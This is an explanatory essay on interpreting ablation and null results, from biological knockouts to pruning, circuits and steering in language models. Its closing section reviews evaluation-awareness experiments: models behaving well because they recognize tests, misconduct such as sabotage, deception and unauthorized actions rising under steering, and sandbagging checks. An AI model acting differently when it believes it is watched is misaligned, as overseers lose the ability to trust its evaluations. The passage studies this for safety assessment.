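Compensation probably does not explain most of the disagreements between knockdowns and knockouts. In *Reverse genetic screening reveals poor correlation between morpholino-induced and mutant phenotypes*, Kok, Shin and colleagues (2015) made mutants for more than 20 zebrafish genes. For ten of these genes, the mutants lacked the defects that earlier papers had reported with morpholinos. They also compared published morpholino defects with a large collection of mutants, which lacked about 80% of the defects.

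They proposed making mutants the standard for deciding what a gene does. That would guard against side effects, but it would have given the wrong answer for *egfl7*. The 80% doesn't show how often mutants compensate, because it includes every defect the morpholinos caused through side effects. A later review, *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, attributes many of the disagreements to side effects and some to compensation.

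Whether researchers find compensation can also depend on when they look. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* reports that human nerve cells compensated for a faulty gene early in their development, but not detectably later.

### Silencing a brain area and destroying it

A temporary edit can also exaggerate what a part does. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing a small part of the motor cortex with a drug severely disrupted the skill. But rats whose motor cortex had been destroyed still had the skill when the researchers first tested them, 5 to 10 days after the lesion. One rat that had both treatments lost the skill under the drug but kept it after the lesion.

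The researchers found the same pattern in zebra finches. A brain area called Nif sends input to another area, HVC, which helps generate the song. Silencing Nif reduced the song to something like the babbling of young birds. After the researchers destroyed Nif, birds did not sing for the first day, but their songs were close to normal when they resumed on the second. They had not practised in between, so they could not have relearned the song.

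Recordings suggested why. When the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain, spontaneous activity in HVC dropped immediately, then recovered over several hours. In a simulation, the song circuit recovered if its neurons could adjust how easily they fired. HVC therefore seems to need either its usual amount of input from Nif or time to adjust to less, but it does not need Nif to store the song. Zero ablation can cause similar damage in a language model if later components depend on an attention head's average output.

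In both the fish and the birds, the temporary edit did more harm than the permanent one. The temporary edit was the better guide to normal function for *egfl7*, but the permanent one was better for Nif, so the size of the difference doesn't show which result to trust.

### What a frozen network cannot do

The fish and the birds recovered because their remaining parts started to work differently. A language model in normal use can't do this, because its weights stay fixed and its later layers only apply the same functions to an altered input. If a researcher leaves a head ablated for a million separate prompts, the model processes the last prompt as it would have if that prompt had come first. During a long answer, a model can react to its own earlier text, as Llama-3.3-70B did when it restarted its answers under steering, but its weights still don't change.

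Making an edit brief does not prevent compensation in a transformer, because the later layers respond immediately unless researchers hold them fixed. By contrast, morpholinos revealed the role of *egfl7* because the emilin genes did not respond to them.

Compensation also occurs when components are removed permanently without retraining. When Gupta and colleagues pruned half of the eligible heads from their models, including many of the main retrieval heads, the remaining components still restored part of the loss in the same pass, though less in larger models. When the heads to prune were chosen at random, the average restoration was around zero. Pruning half of the heads can also remove some that would have compensated.

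In GPT-2, an unchanged component's effect can depend heavily on its input. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of the MLP neurons, chosen by the size of their weights. All 26 heads of the IOI circuit remained, but the name movers favoured the wrong name, and the model chose correctly only 17.7% of the time. Yet its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts general text, was 74.6, lower than the 140.1 of a model with randomly pruned heads. General measures like perplexity can miss the loss of a particular behaviour, so they are a poor way to judge recovery.

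### Relearning after removal

Adaptation in the biological sense requires weight updates. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied small language models that they had trained to label names of people, places and organizations. They ranked neurons by how differently they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and trained the models again on the same task. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1:

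| Stage | DistilBERT, selected neurons | DistilGPT2, selected neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability but recovered about 98% of what it had lost in two passes through the training data, so the removal had a very large momentary effect and a small lasting one. The neurons that took over place names tended to be ones that had already responded to related words. One had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze", and after retraining it also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese". Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a neuron's old and new roles is loose.

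The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret. Removing random neurons did much more damage than removing the selected ones, so a neuron's response to place names was a poor guide to its importance. The score rose by 0.111 in the first two epochs after random pruning, compared with 0.069 after selective pruning, although Lo and colleagues describe recovery after random pruning as slower. The retrained models ended up better than the originals, which suggests that the originals would also have improved with more training.

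Developers sometimes remove whole layers to reduce the compute a model needs, and then train the rest to recover the lost performance. If this works, it shows that the smaller model can learn to perform well without those layers, but not that the original model didn't use them, because the remaining layers may have learned their function during the training.

A different test is to put back what was lost, which biologists call a rescue experiment. Rossi and colleagues did one when they injected emilin mRNA. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) describes pruning half of the weights in LLaMA-7B, estimating what the attention heads' outputs had lost, and adding the main parts back. This restored much of the performance, so the rest of the network could still use the missing signals.

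### Redundancy that grows during training

Training can also change how much a model needs a component even if nobody has removed anything. For example, opposition between neighbouring layers develops gradually during training. Redundancy seems to as well, so the result of an ablation depends on which checkpoint, or saved stage of training, the researcher tests.

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, ablated single heads in Pythia models and measured how well the models still copied repeated text. Soon after the smallest model learned to copy, exactly two heads were necessary, one that attends to the previous token and an induction head. At the end of training, the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters had no necessary head. Ablating any single head left accuracy at 0.95, the same as in the intact model. Removing one or two heads was enough to destroy copying in small models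 and at early checkpoints, but it took three in large models at late checkpoints.

Dong concludes that copying had spread across interchangeable heads, and recommends ablating heads soon after a circuit forms. The joint removals support this conclusion, but accuracy may exaggerate the change because logit differences can grow as a model trains. For example, removing a head that contributes 1.0 to a logit difference of 0.8 changes the answer. If the difference later grows to 4.0, removing the same contribution leaves the answer unchanged, even without any redundancy. Repeating the test with logit differences instead of accuracy would distinguish redundancy from this growth. Model size and training time also need separate comparisons.

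Dong also tested seven abilities at checkpoints fairly early in training. Ablating one necessary head left a median of 17% of the ability, while ablating a random head left all of it. These results come only from the 32 of 120 cases in which at least two heads had already proved individually necessary, so they can't show how often abilities depend on single heads.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* gives related but weaker evidence from OLMo-2-1B. The overlap between the components that matter for different examples of the same task peaked within the first 32 billion training tokens and then declined. This could mean that the work spread across more components, or that the model came to handle different examples in different ways. Ablation could not show which explanation was right, because the model's accuracy was around chance for most of training.

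Testing an early checkpoint is useful for finding out how a circuit first worked, but it cannot replace testing the final model, which may do the same task in another way.

### Crossing ablation with retraining

To separate momentary from lasting effects, a researcher needs four measurements. In this made-up example, they are logit differences:

| | Before further training | After further training |
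|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Component ablated | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Effect of the ablation | 2.0 | 0.3 |

The procedure is:

1. Ablate the component by replacing its output with its mean, and measure the loss. This is the momentary effect.
2. Train the ablated model further, holding the component at the same value throughout. Otherwise it could relearn its old role.
3. Train an intact copy for the same number of steps on the same data.
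4. Subtract the ablated model's result from the intact copy's. This is the lasting effect.

Without the intact copy for comparison, the ablated model would seem to have recovered completely, since its score of 3.1 is higher than the original 3.0. The DistilGPT2 scores have this problem because Lo and colleagues compared the retrained models with the original ones.

There are four possible outcomes:

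| Momentary effect | Lasting effect | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The model uses the component, and the rest of the network did not learn to replace it with this much training |
| Large | Small | The rest of the network learned to replace the component or adjusted to its absence |
| Small | Small | The component does little, or later layers already compensate for its loss |
| Small | Large | The model could do without the component at first, but further training made its absence matter |

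A large effect from both a momentary edit and a lasting one does not prove that the component is irreplaceable. Dong found that models trained for long enough on text without repeated passages could no longer learn to copy when such passages were added. Resetting the weights that determine where attention heads attend restored this ability in all six runs of Pythia-70M, compared with none of six without a reset. A model may therefore fail to recover from a lasting edit because its remaining heads are already specialized for other functions.

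When only the momentary edit has a large effect, a further test can help show whether the model relearned the behaviour. Otchy and colleagues could rule out relearning in their finches because the birds had not practised. A researcher can similarly retrain one ablated copy of the model on data that includes the behaviour and another on data that excludes it and anything closely related. If both copies recover, the ability was probably still in the network, and the remaining components only had to adjust to the missing input. If only the first recovers, the model probably had to relearn the behaviour.

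If both effects are small, retraining has added little information, and the researcher still needs to measure direct effects and remove components jointly to tell an unimportant component from one with backups.

The last outcome, a small momentary effect and a large lasting one, could arise if a backup compensated for the missing component at first and further training then repurposed the backup. To check, the researcher can ablate the component in the intact copy after its further training. If the effect is now large, the training made the model more dependent on the component whether or not anyone had removed it. If the effect is still small, the problem developed only in the model that trained without the component. Training runs vary, so either conclusion needs several runs with different random seeds.

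## Judging a report of little or no effect

Researchers often report that removing a component, or steering against a direction, hardly changed the model's behaviour. Most readers cannot repeat the experiment, so they have to judge from the write-up what the result supports. The component or direction may do very little, later layers may have compensated for the edit, or the edit may have been too weak to test anything.

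### Questions to ask, in order

The order of the questions matters because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones irrelevant. For example, if an edit left its target almost unchanged, good controls can't make the result informative.

1. Which effect did the researchers estimate? A small ablation effect supports the claim that the model can do without the component on these prompts. The claim that the component contributes nothing also needs a small direct effect.
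2. How strong was the edit, and did it change its target? This protects the claim that the researchers tested the component at all. Look for several strengths, and for a separate measurement of the activity they meant to remove.
3. Could the test have found an effect? This separates "there is no effect" from "we did not find one". Look for a margin of error and a positive control, which is a case where the effect exists and the same test detects it.
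4. What did control edits do? This protects the claim that the result is about this component. Random edits of the same size show how much general damage to expect, and such damage can mask a real effect in the opposite direction.
5. Which other components were free to respond? This protects the claim that the component contributes little, as opposed to having a substitute. Look for direct effects, later components held fixed, or joint removals.
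6. What did the researchers measure and average? This protects the claim that nothing changed. Accuracy misses any change too small to flip an answer, and an average can hide prompts that moved in opposite directions.
7. Does the conclusion go beyond the prompts, model and edit that the researchers used? This protects any claim about how the model behaves elsewhere.

A missing answer doesn't make a result wrong, but it limits the claim that the result can support.

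### How large a contribution a small drop can hide

If later layers restore a share f of a component's direct contribution, only the rest appears as a drop in the output. A reader who knows the drop T can work backwards:

contribution = T / (1 − f)

| Share restored (f) | Contribution implied by a drop of 0.1 | Largest contribution allowed by a drop of 0 ± 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
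| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The last column is for studies that find no drop. The formula gives a contribution of zero for them whatever f is, but the true drop could be as large as the margin of error. If that margin is 0.05 and later layers restore 95%, the component could still contribute 1.0.

A value of f from another study can be badly wrong. Removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 0.28. With the 70% restoration reported for the Chinchilla model, the formula gives a contribution of 0.93. The heads actually contributed 2.52, so f was 0.89. In Pythia-1B, removing the chosen heads raised the logit difference by 0.23, so any f below 1 would give a negative contribution, although the heads had contributed 0.80. The share restored, f, therefore has to be measured on the same component,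 task and model.

Measuring f properly means measuring the component's direct effect, and a researcher who has done that can simply report it. The formula is more useful to someone reading a study that gives only the drop. That reader can ask how much restoration it would take to hide a contribution large enough to matter:

f needed = 1 − T / contribution

If a study measures a drop of 0.1 after ablating a component, the component could still contribute 0.5, but only if later layers restored 80% of that contribution. GPT-2 small restored more than 80% for the name movers, so the study could not rule out a contribution of 0.5 for a late head in a similar model.

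The calculation also has to include the margins of error. Suppose the drop is 0.10 ± 0.05 and the share restored is 0.70 ± 0.20, where both margins are 95% limits. Combining the extremes gives contributions from 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10 to 0.15 / 0.1 = 1.5. This overstates the uncertainty, because both errors are unlikely to be at their extremes at once. Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a ratio, gives about 0.14 to 1.1 if the errors are independent. This interval extends much further above the best estimate of 0.33 than below it. If both figures come from the same prompts, their errors are not independent, and it is better to resample the prompts many times and recalculate both figures each time.

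Like other measures based on direct effects, the calculation doesn't work for components that act mainly through later ones.

### Circuits that pass one test and fail another

Researchers who report a circuit usually show that removing it hurts performance on the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* adds tests for consistency and specificity. A circuit is consistent if the same components matter for different examples of a task, and specific if removing it hurts performance on its own task more than on other tasks.

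The study covers six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers kept the 10% of components with the highest scores. A task's circuit was the set of components that they had kept for at least half of the examples. They set this circuit to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing a random set of the same size and type. They did all this with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP:

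| | Heads and MLP layers | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% (EAP-IG), 78.4% (RelP) | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points, 5.4 points | 29.4 points, 26.8 points |

Removing most circuits lowered accuracy more than removing the random sets, so those circuits passed the usual test of necessity. But for circuits made of heads and MLP layers, removing an unrelated task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. A large drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that such a circuit is the mechanism for one particular task. Much of the overlap between circuits comes from MLP layers, which made up 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B.

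A specificity gap near zero is a report of little effect, and measuring it by accuracy is risky. If removing either circuit reduces accuracy to chance, the gap is zero even if one removal did far more damage inside the network. Logit differences would be less prone to this problem. Zero ablation doesn't seem to explain the result, since the conclusions also held with mean ablation.

The study also contains a plainer null result. Removing the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy on the task unchanged. That is good evidence that the models can choose the right name without those neurons, but not that the neurons contribute nothing:

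- Accuracy could have hidden a fall in the logit difference.
- The attention heads were free to respond, and they do most of the known work on this task in GPT-2 small.
- Neuron circuits typically covered only about 4% of the neurons that scored highly on a given example. The edit may have left most of the relevant neurons in place.

Some components belonged to only one of two tasks' circuits. For IOI and two other tasks, removing these exclusive components did little more damage than removing random ones. The researchers suggest that these components are noise from the scoring method, or that they matter but cannot support the task on their own. Compensation is another possible explanation, because the components shared by both circuits were still there. Removing both groups together would test this, as long as the effect is measured by logit difference rather than by an accuracy that has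 already hit its floor.

A component's absence from a published circuit is also weak evidence that it has little effect. The circuits that the two scoring methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined heads and MLP layers. With EAP-IG alone, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

Even a single search method can find different circuits for the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for the task of copying a repeated sequence. They varied only how common the copied tokens were in the training data, and ran each search three times. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

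A search that discards connections with little effect tends to keep only one of two interchangeable connections, and a small difference in the prompts can decide which. A connection is therefore often left out of a circuit because ablating it had little effect, which doesn't show that the model doesn't use it. The way researchers score a circuit can also hide missing connections. One common shortcut keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, which raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

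Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the models copy rare and common tokens by different computations. They report this null result unusually well. Their test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. They also built a positive control by training small transformers on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorized pair. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for each rule, and the search then detected the difference. They state that the test could miss differences between token positions, or between features inside a component. The positive control is the weakest part of their report, because copying and recalling probably differ much more than two ways of copying would.

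### Suppressing awareness of being tested

A null result can matter more in a safety assessment. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and may behave well for that reason. Developers have therefore tried steering against the model's internal representation of being tested to see whether its behaviour gets worse. If it doesn't, they have some reason to expect the good behaviour to carry over to real use.

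Anthropic has published several of these experiments in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers selected 14 directions that seemed related to awareness of being tested. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, such as one for fake or suspicious content. The other four were differences in activation between paired prompts, such as a description of a test and a description of an ordinary conversation. The researchers steered against each direction at every token while the model worked through 100 scenarios that offered a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting incriminating files.

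Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with four paired-prompt vectors, and on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in April with three. Both later tests included automated audits, in which another model invents scenarios and scores the responses.

| Model and test | Effect of suppression on bad behaviour |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, 100 unethical opportunities | Rose from 0 to at most 8–9%, depending on the vector |
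| Sonnet 4.5, 50 chances to sabotage research | Rose from 0 to a few percent |
| Sonnet 4.5, financial crimes | Stayed at 0 |
| Opus 4.6, automated audits | Moderate rise with one vector, mainly in cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions |
| Opus 4.6, blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime | Stayed near 0 |
| Opus 4.6, deception on request and flattery | Stayed near 0 |
| Mythos Preview, automated audits | Moderate rise, mainly in cooperation with misuse, with limited effects on deception and power-seeking |

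The first result is good evidence that something related to awareness of testing affects behaviour. Steering against ten random features caused no misaligned actions on the same 100 scenarios. Anthropic matched the random features in length to the chosen features but not to the paired-prompt vectors, so the control is weaker for those vectors. The increase could also have occurred because a vector partly represents ethical behaviour as well as testing, or because the steering impaired the model's reasoning.

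The near-zero results are harder to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in only about 10% of the financial-crimes scenarios, compared with over 80% of the first set, so there may have been less awareness to suppress. Small samples can also miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent trials, its true rate of misbehavior could still be about 3%, or about 6% with 50 trials.

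For Opus 4.6, Anthropic checked whether steering had removed the model's awareness of being tested. In the blackmail test, researchers used an activation oracle to describe in words the model's activations at 50 random tokens of each answer. They counted the model as aware if any description suggested that it thought it was in a test. Steering nearly eliminated explicit mentions of testing and substantially reduced this hidden awareness, but the hidden rate remained fairly high. Counting only explicit mentions would have made the suppression look almost complete.

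The check may overstate how much awareness remained. If the oracle wrongly reported awareness at 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag 64% of answers that contained no awareness. Even so, the blackmail result can't show how the model would behave if it believed the scenario was real.

A made-up example shows how much partial suppression can hide. Suppose a model recognizes a test in 90% of runs and always behaves well when it does. When it doesn't, it misbehaves 10% of the time:

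| | Runs in which it recognizes the test | Runs in which it misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90% | 1% |
| Partial suppression | 60% | 4% |
| Complete suppression | 0% | 10% |

With partial suppression, a test of 50 scenarios would have a 13% chance of finding no misbehaviour, and on average it would understate the true rate by more than half.

Stronger steering isn't an easy solution because it can make the output garbled or otherwise unusual. The Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tests used a strength of 0.1, where 1.0 is the average length of an activation in the model's middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength that kept such output negligible. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had tuned the strength case by case and discarded incoherent answers. It called for more systematic methods.

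Compensation could also weaken the suppression. The two 2026 tests added the vector at every layer, which is harder for later layers to cancel than a single edit. But the prompt still contains whatever clues first revealed the test, and the model can process them again at each layer. The researchers also suppressed only one vector at a time. Several representations might each be enough to keep the model behaving cautiously, and only suppressing them together would reveal this.

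Opposite effects can also cancel in an average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases where the model's internal state suggested that the model thought a scenario was fake, but it took the unauthorized action anyway. Suppressing awareness might make such a model behave better in some scenarios and worse in others. The researchers found these cases by translating activations into words, a method that can reveal awareness but cannot show whether it changed the behaviour.

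The same questions apply to tests of ability. Anthropic also suppressed the awareness vectors, and vectors related to refusal, while Opus 4.6 answered biology questions. Accuracy did not change significantly, so the test gave no evidence that the model was deliberately underperforming. But steering can damage performance. If suppression recovered 3 points of hidden ability but also did 3 points of damage, the score would stay the same. Random vectors of the same length help to estimate the damage, although they may do more or less of it than the vectors being tested.

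Anthropic wrote of Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 that evaluation awareness had "so far shown only modest behavioral effects". That fairly describes most of these experiments, though suppressing this awareness raised deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. The finding is a weaker basis for predicting behaviour in real use, where the awareness might be absent and not just reduced. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes the related criticism that the assessment of that model underestimates evaluation awareness and that some of its verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant.

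A positive control would make a null result much more convincing. *Tim Hua's Shortform* mentions training models to act differently when they are being evaluated. Developers could train a copy of the model under assessment to misbehave only when it sees no sign of a test, then apply the same steering vectors at the same strength to that copy in test scenarios. If the copy starts to misbehave, the method can expose at least that kind of hidden behaviour, and a null result on the original model is stronger evidence. If the copy keeps behaving well, the suppression is too weak to support a conclusion about either model. Passing this control would not guarantee that the method catches every case, because a trained-in habit may be easier to expose than one that developed by itself.
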